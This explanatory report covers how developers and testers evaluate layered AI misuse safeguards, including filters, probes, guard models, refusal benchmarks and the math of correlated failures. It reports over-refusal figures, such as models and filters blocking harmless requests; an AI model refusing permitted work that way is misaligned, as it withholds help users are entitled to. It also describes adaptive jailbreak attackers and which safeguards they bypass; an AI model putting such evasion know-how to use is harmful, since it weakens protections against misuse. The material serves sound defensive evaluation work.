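# Testing AI safeguards singly and as a whole system: why there is no common standard

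## What a safeguard stack is and the two ways of testing it

Companies that sell access to strong AI models try to stop customers from using them for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. A safeguard is any single measure with that aim, also called a "control" or "mitigation" in parts of the literature. Developers seldom rely on just one. They train the model to refuse, filter what users send and what the model writes back, check who the customers are, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. A safeguard stack is the whole set of safeguards that protects one deployed AI system, in the order and settings in which they run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists similar components for its own stack: classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden), safety training, access controls and monitoring after the fact.

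There are two ways to test a stack. A component test checks one safeguard on its own, for instance by running a filter on several thousand messages that experts have already labelled and counting its mistakes. A system test checks the whole stack as a user or an attacker would encounter it. Developers do both, but developers, governments and outside testers have no agreed method that covers both and specifies how a result of one kind bears on a result of the other.

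### One request on its way through a stack

Suppose someone wants a model's help in breaking into a hospital's computers. They face an account check before they can send any message. The developer may require proof of identity, reserve the most sensitive capabilities for approved customers, and close the service to some countries altogether. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts all of these as access control in *Frontier Mitigations*, a report on its members' current practice. The Forum adds that a developer may give verified users, such as vaccine researchers, a version of the model with fewer restrictions than the public gets. One model can therefore come in several deployment configurations, each with its own users, access rules and safeguards. When OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra on writing software exploits, it noted that they reflected a configuration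 named Daybreak Blue and not the default product.

Next, an input filter automatically checks the message for forbidden content. To build one, developers can ask a language model whether the text is harmful, which takes little work to set up but becomes slow and expensive at volume. They can train a dedicated classifier, which takes more work up front but costs less per message. Or they can use a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). A probe adds almost no delay but generally has to be retrained for each new version of the model. Developers also choose what happens after a detection. The system can stop the request, end the session or pass the case to a person. Anthropic explains that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 instead make the system fall back to a weaker model, Claude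 Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

If the filter finds nothing, the model may still refuse the request. Developers train it to refuse using examples of good refusals and ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems. This training changes the model's behavior but leaves its capabilities largely intact. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a reworded one, and that later training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the refusals.

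An output filter then checks the answer. A purpose-built classifier can do this while the model is still writing and cut the answer short.

A developer that keeps logs can review an account after the conversation ends, looking for patterns that don't show in any single message, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces. Software flags content and people judge the hard cases. At Microsoft, for example, authorised employees look at flagged content from the Azure OpenAI Service. Human reviewers handle ambiguity better than filters do, but they are slow, and they have to read what users may have thought was private.

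The order of the safeguards matters for measurement because each one receives only what the earlier ones let through. The output filter in a running stack therefore checks a small and unusual selection of cases.

### Three ways of sorting safeguards

The Forum divides safeguards into five classes. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, mainly by removing documents from the training data. Behavioural alignment is the training that produces refusals. Detection and intervention includes filters, probes and human reviewers. Access control determines who may use the model and what the model may do, such as whether it can reach the internet or needs a person's approval before it runs code. The fifth class, supporting ecosystem measures, helps other people's defences, for example by warning the authorities or supporting the screening of DNA orders.

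Two of these classes did not appear in the request's path through the system. Support for the wider ecosystem lies outside the deployed system, and any capability limitation took place before the model was released. The Forum is cautious about capability limitation because the biology that helps design a vaccine overlaps with the biology that helps a poisoner, and because a user can supply the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation.

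The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, sorts safeguards by purpose. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, system safeguards stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep that person out altogether, and maintenance safeguards make sure the other two keep working over time. Filters and refusals are system safeguards, and the identity check is an access safeguard. The later review is harder to place, because it restricts access if it ends in a ban but looks more like maintenance if the developer learns of a new jailbreak from it (an input, or a method of making inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent). The Institute's scheme leaves out protection against theft of the model.

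*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which the research organisation GovAI published in August 2026, gives a third classification, with five practices on three levels. Data filtering and post-training are at the model level, monitoring and access control at the deployment level, and evaluation before release at the governance level. So GovAI treats evaluation itself as a safeguard, because the results shape the release conditions and the design of the other safeguards.

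These schemes differ in what they count as part of the system, though none of them is wrong. A tester who promises to examine "all the safeguards" is therefore promising different things under different schemes. Maintenance safeguards are especially easy to leave out, because a week-long test can hardly show whether a developer will fix a jailbreak discovered next year.

### Why developers use layers

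In safety engineering, defence in depth means putting several imperfect barriers in a row, so that the failure of one need not end in harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with slices of Swiss cheese in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Every slice has holes, and a threat gets through only where the holes line up. Their slices are training, deployment measures such as filters, monitoring after deployment, and finally society's ability to absorb harm. They argue that every current technique is flawed, but that a combination can protect much better than any one of them. This is true as long as the layers do not share a weakness.

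The same update reports that attackers who could try ten times succeeded about half the time with prompt injections, here meaning inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. One study that recruited attackers from the public collected more than 60,000 successful attacks of this sort. The ten-try success rates came from developers' reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025 and fell over that period, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. A more lasting finding by Bengio and colleagues is that there are important gaps in what anyone knows about how safeguards perform in the real world. They attribute these gaps partly to developers building and releasing models too quickly for others to test the safeguards under realistic conditions or gather data systematically.

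### Three basic measures

Most test results can be reduced to three rates, and an invented example shows how they differ. A tester sends a stack 200 harmful requests, all using the same jailbreak, and then 1,000 harmless ones.

| What happens to the request | Harmful (200) | Harmless (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter stops it | 150 | 20 |
| Model refuses | 30 | 10 |
| Output filter stops the answer | 12 | 5 |
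| User gets an answer | 8 | 965 |

A grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, reads the eight answers in the middle column and finds two of them useless. That leaves six harmful answers to 200 requests. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, is therefore 3 per cent.

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks or the model itself refuses. Here it is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5 per cent. Testers need this number alongside the attack success rate because a stack could be perfectly safe by refusing everything, but it would then be useless. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

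A single safeguard's block rate is the share of inputs it stops, whatever the model would have answered. The input filter blocks 75 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The output filter blocks 60 per cent of the harmful requests that get as far as an answer (12 out of 20). The table doesn't show how it would have done on the other 180.

An input filter's block rate counts every request it stops, whatever the model would have answered. Suppose the model would have refused 140 of the 150 requests that the filter stopped. The filter then changed the outcome of at most ten requests, but its block rate is still 75 per cent. A high block rate therefore does not establish a large gain in safety, though readers of a developer's report can easily mistake one for the other. With the fallback on Claude Fable 5, the user still gets an answer, but not from the model the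 attacker was targeting, so a tester has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a block.

### What each kind of test is for

The Frontier Model Forum's examples of component tests include measuring a classifier's precision and recall (the share of its alarms that are right and the share of harmful cases it catches), the rate at which a detector spots jailbreaks, and how reliably a model's trained refusals hold up when the wording changes. It suggests having AI models write varied test cases to uncover kinds of input that nobody had thought of. The Forum expects such tests to show exactly where each weakness is, early enough for a targeted repair. For example, if an output filter performs badly in Portuguese, its builders can learn this before the rest of the stack exists, and they know what to retrain. A test of the finished stack might miss the fault for months because the input filter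 happened to stop the same requests.

System tests show more clearly how the safeguards will behave in deployment, and they can reveal faults that arise only when parts that work correctly in isolation are combined. For example, an output filter may judge finished answers very well, but if the product shows each word as the model produces it, the user will have read the answer before the filter has judged it, a fault that no test of the filter alone would find.

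Several groups can run system tests. A company's own staff know the model best but share the company's blind spots. Outside red teams, specialists who play the attacker, bring experience with other developers' models. Some firms also open their systems to selected researchers or pay bounties to anyone who reports a flaw. Because results depend heavily on how closely the test resembles real use, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, and sometimes more, to err on the side of caution. Safety engineering also has formal methods for finding hazards in how parts interact, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the Forum thinks could be valuable here but says is not yet common practice.

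The AI Security Institute likewise accepts evidence from red-teaming single components or all safeguards combined, as part of a five-step process for evaluating safeguards. Developers can therefore choose either method, and if two choose differently, their published results can't be compared.

The Forum's list of continuing work includes standardised approaches for testing both individual controls and integrated systems. It separately lists empirical validation of safeguards against realistic threats. The second item is more fundamental, because developers could all agree on one test and still not know whether a good score means that fewer people come to harm.

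### Why release decisions now depend on the answer

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards contain the abilities it has. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies made the first argument about biological weapons. A 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes the change. Anthropic moved to the second argument with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind and xAI with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 in August. By then, all four said that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons, but that safeguards would prevent it.

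The evidence they offered was uneven. The post credits Anthropic and OpenAI with decent evidence of robustness, though not a complete argument, and found almost no information from Google DeepMind. xAI reported that even without filters its model answered none of the harmful requests in a test, and 1 per cent of them under a jailbreak. This tested only one component, the trained refusals, and the score was excellent. Yet the post notes that the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. The post allows that xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrow, but a reader who saw only the score could not have known that.

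Developers have since come to depend more on safeguards. Anthropic thinks that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards can give significant uplift even to well-resourced attackers. Uplift is the amount by which an AI system raises someone's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with other available means. Once a developer believes this about a model, its case for a wide release depends on the safeguard stack. Anthropic started with a very broad biology filter for Claude Fable 5, even though it blocked harmless questions, because the alternative, as the company describes it, was to hold the model back until the filter had become much more precise.

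In November 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei writes that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Separately, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect it against theft and improve its alignment, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

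The standard in that sentence is Anthropic's own, and the shortfall is in one component of the stack. Another company with equally good classifiers could decide that its account checks and monitoring compensate for the shortfall, and release its model. That decision might be right, but the company would need to test its whole stack to begin to show it.

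## Testing one safeguard at a time

To test a filter, a tester must choose harmful inputs that it should block and harmless inputs that it should let through, and decide how suspicious an input must look before the filter blocks it. These choices are harder than counting the filter's mistakes afterwards, and two careful testers who choose differently can publish very different numbers for the same filter.

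### From inputs to error rates

The harmful inputs can be plain requests, written as someone with no jailbreak experience would write them, or requests that an attacker has reworked to get past safeguards. Researchers often start from a public collection such as JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless counterparts.

The choice of harmless inputs matters just as much. Few filters will block a request for a pancake recipe, so testing with everyday requests makes a filter look precise. Requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen program, are a harder test. OR-Bench, another public collection, consists of such requests.

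Next comes the operating point, the threshold at which the tester sets the detector. Most filters give each input *x* a score *s(x)* and block it if the score reaches a threshold *t*. Two error rates follow:

- miss rate = share of harmful inputs with *s(x)* < *t*
- false alarm rate = share of harmless inputs with *s(x)* ≥ *t*

The block rate on harmful inputs is one minus the miss rate. Raising *t* lets more harmful inputs through and blocks fewer harmless ones, and lowering it does the opposite. A developer can get almost any miss rate by adjusting *t*, so a published miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

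Some testers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing designs during development, but a deployed filter runs at one threshold, and only the errors at that threshold affect its users.

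A filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 inputs of each kind, it raises 910 alarms, and 99 per cent of them are right. If a service receives 1,000 harmful messages a day among 10 million harmless ones, the same filter catches 900 harmful messages but also blocks 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is then right, even though neither error rate has changed. The precision a developer quotes from a balanced test set therefore won't hold in use, where harmful inputs are much rarer.

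### Seven safeguards and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards separately on the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They placed each safeguard around two small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) from 2023: Vicuna-7B, which refuses little, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses a great deal. They made Vicuna the main target because attacks on a model that refuses nearly everything rarely succeed with or without a safeguard, which leaves little to measure.

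Two of the safeguards inspect the wording of a request. A likelihood filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, and a token-anomaly statistic checks for odd fragments of text without using a model. A guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters, checks both the request and the answer against a safety policy. Two linear probes read the protected model's activations, one in a middle layer and one in an early layer. The last two safeguards never block anything outright. A priming prompt is a standing instruction meant to make the model more likely to refuse, and a perturbation aggregator runs several slightly garbled copies of the request and uses the majority response. The researchers set each adjustable threshold to block 1 per cent of 805 general instructions.

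Two adaptive attackers, which change their attacks in response to the safeguards they face, then tried to get harmful answers past each safeguard. The first was a genetic search, an optimisation program that keeps its most promising attempts and varies them. The second was a language model that read the target's replies and revised its own requests. Each attacker ran three times from independent starting points, which makes 300 attempts per safeguard. For comparison, the researchers also sent the requests on their own and with one ready-made attack that never changed.

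The table below gives the results on Vicuna in per cent. A dash marks a safeguard that makes no block decision, and the last column covers JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

| Safeguard | Blocked, plain | Blocked, ready-made attack | Blocked, genetic search | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, language model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 74 | 22 | 8 |
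| Likelihood filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Guard model | 98 | 98 | 96 | 3 | 19 | 26 |
| Middle-layer probe | 89 | 22 | 0 | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Early-layer probe | 21 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Priming prompt | – | – | – | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Perturbation aggregator | – | – | – | 65 | 19 | 20 |

At the same threshold, the likelihood filter blocked every request containing the ready-made attack and none of those from the genetic search. A developer who tested only with the ready-made attack would have reported a 100% block rate.

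The middle-layer probe separated JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests from its harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked 89 per cent of the plain harmful requests and none of the optimised ones. Lowering the threshold would not easily fix this, because even the highest-scoring optimised request scored well below it, and the probe was already blocking 26 per cent of the harmless requests.

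That 26 per cent is far above the 1 per cent false alarm rate the researchers had aimed for. Their threshold blocked roughly 1 per cent of the everyday instructions they used for calibration, but 15 per cent of a sample from OR-Bench and 26 per cent of JailbreakBench's harmless set. A false alarm rate measured on the kind of text used to choose the threshold may be badly wrong for other text. The early-layer probe had a related fault. It distinguished two harmless collections from each other (AUROC 0.87) better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones (0.64), so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

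The guard model was the only safeguard that substantially reduced the genetic search's success rate, cutting it from 74 to 3 per cent. It seems to have made very little difference to the language-model attacker, which got harmful answers in 19 per cent of attempts with the guard model and 22 per cent with no safeguard, though the comparison is rough because the attacker searched separately in each condition. The language-model attacker used a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search, so extra effort can't explain its better result against the guard model.

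The ranking of the safeguards also changed with the attacker. The priming prompt had no effect against the genetic search, but against the language model it gave the lowest attack success rate of all, 7 per cent. It also led Vicuna to refuse 39 per cent of harmless requests, which is a drawback. Even so, a developer who could use only one safeguard would choose a different one depending on which attacker was used in the test.

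Some results depended on which model was protected. The likelihood filter, the token-anomaly statistic and the guard model had identical block rates on Vicuna and Llama-2, because their block decisions in this test rested on the request alone. The probes read the model itself, so their rates changed. The middle-layer probe blocked about half of the requests from the genetic search on Llama-2, compared with none on Vicuna, but most of the attacks it stopped would have failed anyway. The 48 blocked requests were ones for which the search had found no way past the probe, and with no safeguard present the search had succeeded on only one of them. The aggregator's effect also depended on the model. When the researchers replayed attacks developed against the unprotected model, the aggregator cut attack success on Vicuna from 76 to 54 per cent, but on Llama-2 the figure was 15 per cent without it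 and 17 per cent with it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's measured strength depends on the combination of safeguards, attacker and target model, and that a figure quoted without all of these can't be applied to other settings. Their percentages don't apply to the products of late 2026, because they tested small, old models with single messages, and one of their seven safeguards never activated in the main comparison. Their finding that strength depends on the attacker is better supported, because other researchers have found the same with different safeguards and models.

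### Fixed and adaptive test sets

In *SoK*, a review that appeared at a 2026 security conference, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) surveyed several dozen filters and similar safeguards, which they call guardrails. They found a fragmented field in which each team tends to build for its own scenario and report success against particular jailbreak benchmarks. Many evaluations left out how often a guardrail blocks harmless requests and how much it slows the system down. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the automated graders in common use define "success" differently, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

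To get comparable numbers, Wang and colleagues ran their own tests of 13 versions of nine guardrails against nine attacks. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, caught every input from two of the attacks and none from two others.

Prompt Guard's miss rate was 100 per cent against both attacks, but the consequences were very different. One attack consisted of 315 harmful requests in Bengali, and Llama-3-8B, the model behind Prompt Guard, gave a harmful answer to 4 per cent of them. The other attack unfolded over several messages and adapted as it went, and the model gave harmful answers 91 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore report two figures for every guardrail: the share of attacks that pass it and the share that end in a harmful answer.

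The nine attacks also differed in how far they adapted. Three used fixed inputs, three used inputs tailored to the model but the same for every guardrail, and three adjusted to each guardrail. In the version that checks requests, GuardReasoner, a guardrail that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, had the lowest average attack success, at 13.5 per cent. The adaptive attack over several messages succeeded against it 92 per cent of the time. Without that attack, the average would be below 4 per cent, so the result depends heavily on whether the test set includes it.

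With a fixed test set, every safeguard faces the same inputs, anyone who has the set can repeat the test, and a change in the score means that something in the system has changed. But a fixed set doesn't show how a safeguard handles an attacker who adapts, and it becomes less useful once developers start tuning their safeguards to it. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) doesn't publish its attacks and gives only authorised reviewers controlled access to them, both because the attacks work and because developers could tune their safeguards to them. This secrecy slows the tuning but makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat.

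Adaptive tests come closer to what a determined person would do, but their results are harder to compare. Each safeguard faces different inputs, so the score reflects the attacker's skill, budget and luck as well as the safeguard's quality. If one developer's red team spends a week on a filter and another's spends a month, the second developer may report a higher attack success rate only because its team spent longer.

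A guardrail can also add delay, use memory and annoy users, and Wang and colleagues tried to combine all of this in one ranking. They rescaled five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them: attack success, misses, added delay, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard came first, although it missed 60 per cent of attacks on average. The version of GuardReasoner with the lowest attack success came last, because it was slow, used a lot of memory and blocked many harmless requests. The five separate measures are more useful than the ranking, which gives added delay as much weight as attack success. That order could be sensible for a cheap customer-service chatbot, but it is close to the reverse of what a developer would want for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

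### BioTIER, a fixed test of refusals

Refusals need a slightly different test because the model has no threshold that a tester can adjust. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes one for biology, built at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 requests by hand, and each was included only if reviewers agreed on it after three rounds. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, and 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but could also be exploited, which verified scientists might be allowed to ask about. The other 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close to the boundary.

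The researchers sent every request ten times to each of 52 models. If the service's own filter stopped a request, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the response contained the substance of what the user asked for. Partial answers counted as answers, as did warnings followed by the information. The three models didn't check whether the information was correct, so the score bounds what a user could obtain but doesn't measure uplift.

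On the dangerous set, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless set, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent, and its wrong refusals clustered in topics near the boundary between harmless and dangerous. The two sets are most useful together, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have ranked near the top on the dangerous set alone, and DeepSeek-V3.1 near the top on the harmless set alone.

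BioTIER is also not purely a component test, because it measures everything behind the developer's interface together, which may be the model's trained refusals, a filter or both. In July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, the researchers repeated the test on four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous set had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. Almost all of its refusals now came from a filter at the interface, whereas none had in the first run, so anyone who took the figures as a measure of the model's training would have misread the rise. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and Grok 4.20 from 80.2 to 68.0, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95. A BioTIER score therefore needs a date and, ideally, a note of which safeguard produced the refusals.

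Other developers have begun to cite the benchmark. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model, Beam, a score of 64.6 per cent on the dangerous set, second among the 13 models in its comparison. That rank depends on which models are included, since more than a dozen of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues first tested scored higher.

All the requests are single messages with no jailbreak attached. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a shorter account of the project, lists tests of jailbreak robustness as future work. A high score therefore shows that a model recognises dangerous requests when nobody is trying to hide them. The middle-layer probe in the seven-safeguard experiment could also do this for 89 per cent of requests.

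### Different safeguards, different units

Testers can score a filter by its block rate, but they need another measure for the removal of dangerous material from training data, which blocks nothing. One example from October 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release with open weights. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the developer's filters, so Moonshot had reason to work on the model itself. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material left in, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

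In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the model gets the program's source code, the program itself and a short hint, and solves a task if it takes control of the program within three attempts. Maier values the comparison because developers rarely publish results with and without a safeguard, but considers the effect modest. That seems right, since the removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, while everything else that had changed since Kimi K3 raised it by far more. Moonshot had traced the hacking skill partly to security content scattered through general training data, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can also piece together dangerous abilities from documents that each look harmless. Either could explain why so much of the skill survived.

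The guard model in the seven-safeguard experiment blocked 98 per cent of plain harmful requests, and Moonshot's data removal reduced a hacking score by about a tenth, to 81 per cent. These figures don't show which safeguard is stronger, because they measure different things. The 98 per cent is a share of requests, most of which the model behind the guard would have refused anyway, while the 81 per cent is a share of tasks that the model can complete for a user it is willing to help. A jailbreak might take the guard model's figure close to zero, but the lost hacking skill stays lost unless someone supplies the missing knowledge or trains it back in. Even the size of Moonshot's effect depends on how it is reported, since the same removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

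Even a single safeguard can be measured in different units. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers AI systems that act in a physical environment, such as robots. It scores each guardrail by the share of unsafe instructions that get past it and by the share that end in the physical harm the attacker wanted. The second figure is typically lower, because a robot can accept a dangerous instruction and then fail to carry it out. A more capable robot would raise the second figure without any change to the guardrail.

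To compare data removal with a filter, a tester would have to measure both by the same outcome, such as the share of hacking tasks a given attacker completes with each safeguard in place. That requires a model, an attacker and a set of tasks, which is much of what a system test needs.

### What component tests are good for

Component tests are most useful for diagnosis. When Marshall and colleagues sorted the models' errors by topic, they found that a single theme accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the dangerous requests that the four most cautious models had wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request on that theme. An overall refusal rate of 95 per cent would not have revealed this weakness. The researchers don't name the theme publicly, but a developer with access to the benchmark knows what to fix.

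Tests of a single safeguard also take little time and compute. Counting blocks needs no grader because the log records the filter's decisions, and a filter that reads only the request can be tested without running the protected model. Its block rates then hold for the next model, as long as the inputs stay the same. Even a quick test can expose a component that does nothing. A developer could have learned in an afternoon that the token-anomaly statistic blocked no plain requests and no attacks in the main comparison, on either model.

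Fixed inputs also make the tests repeatable. The plain requests and the ready-made attack were identical in all three of Alotaibi and Ahmed's runs, while the adaptive searches produced different inputs each time. A developer can rerun a fixed set after every update to check whether a filter has got worse, much as the July rerun of BioTIER showed declines in GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20.

Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing components for these reasons, but warn against combining the results into an estimate for the whole stack. They also attacked assembled stacks, and in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than the component results had implied.

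## Predicting the whole stack from its parts

A developer who has measured each safeguard may calculate how well the stack works instead of attacking the assembled system, which takes much longer. The usual method is to multiply the miss rates. If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, together they should miss 1 per cent, and a third of the same quality would bring the figure down to 0.1 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this arithmetic as the claim behind layering and adds the condition that the layers fail independently, meaning that learning one safeguard missed an attack does not change the odds that another missed it too.

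For two safeguards that receive the same input, an exact formula covers the cases where that condition doesn't hold:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 10 per cent, the square root comes to 0.09, and the result depends on ρ as follows:

- ρ = 0 (independent): 0.01 + 0 = 1 per cent
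- ρ = 0.3: 0.01 + 0.027 = 3.7 per cent
- ρ = 0.6: 0.01 + 0.054 = 6.4 per cent

At ρ = 1 the safeguards miss exactly the same attacks, so the combined miss rate is 10 per cent and the second safeguard adds nothing. At lower correlations, a second safeguard can still be worth having. At ρ = 0.6 it stops more than a third of the attacks that got past the first, though multiplying the miss rates would predict nine-tenths. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends layering on the ground that no single technique makes an AI system safe enough. That argument doesn't depend on the safeguards failing independently, but a developer's figure of 1 per cent does.

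### Why separately built safeguards fail together

One reason is common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together from a single cause. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, illustrate this with the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of its address system. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces about 13 times the work of breaking into one. If all 13 contain the same back door, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the other 12 with hardly any extra effort. A stack whose input and output filters are copies of one model has a similar weakness.

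Removing every common cause of this kind would still not make the failures independent. The proof comes from software engineering, where some projects asked several teams to write the same program, hoping that no two would make the same mistake. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled what happens when the teams work entirely separately.

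Their model gives each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the probability that a program picked at random from all those the teams might have written fails on *x*. Two separately written programs fail independently on any particular input, so the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive. Averaging over all of them gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

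Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives the squared mean difficulty, (E[θ])². The probability that both fail is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain why in *Modelling software design diversity*. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

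The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose that nine-tenths of attacks are easy to spot and each filter misses 5 per cent of them, while each filter misses 55 per cent of the remaining tenth. Every filter then misses 10 per cent overall. Two of them miss 3.25 per cent together, even though they share no code, data or staff. The error also grows with each added layer:

| Filters in the stack | Multiplication predicts | Stack misses |
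|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

With five filters, multiplying the individual miss rates underestimates how much gets through by a factor of 500. Almost everything that gets through belongs to the hard tenth, and a sixth filter with the same weakness would miss more than half of what the first five missed.

Experiments with software are consistent with the model. Littlewood and colleagues describe one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of a program and ran them on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some three-version systems were less reliable than some single versions, so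 the average benefit didn't guarantee that a particular combination would be more reliable than a given single version.

A designer can do better by choosing safeguards that find different inputs hard. If safeguards A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the variance in the formula gives way to their covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If A tends to be strong where B is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than multiplication predicts. Littlewood and Strigini call designing for this "tailored diversity", which means making each layer especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. They were writing about intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins, and they advised measuring each detector separately for each type of attack.

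An invented example shows why it helps to know each filter's miss rate by type of attack. Half of the attacks on a stack are in English and half are in other languages. Filter A misses 2 per cent of the English attacks and 30 per cent of the others, while filter B misses 20 per cent and 4 per cent. Their overall miss rates are 16 and 12 per cent, which multiply to 1.9 per cent. Within each type of attack, the pair can't miss more than its better filter does. The joint miss rate is therefore at most 2 per cent for English and 4 per cent for the rest, or 3 per cent overall, however correlated the misses are. If the misses are independent within each type, the overall joint rate is 0.8 per cent.

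The weak point of this method is that attackers choose the mix of attacks. Once they learn that the stack is weaker in other languages, they will stop writing in English and the ceiling will rise to 4 per cent. They may also invent a type of attack that the tester had no category for.

### Similar judges and a set of rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards for AI agents fail together. In these agents, a model carries out tasks by running commands or changing files, and the safeguards check each action before it runs. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them all on the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

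| Pair | Missed alone | Multiplication predicts | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For the two judges, the exact formula implies a correlation of about 0.43. When one missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. The combined result for the rules and the judge was very close to what multiplication predicts.

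Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers, of the same average quality, that would have produced it. Under the stricter of two counting methods, which treats referring an action to a human as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1.

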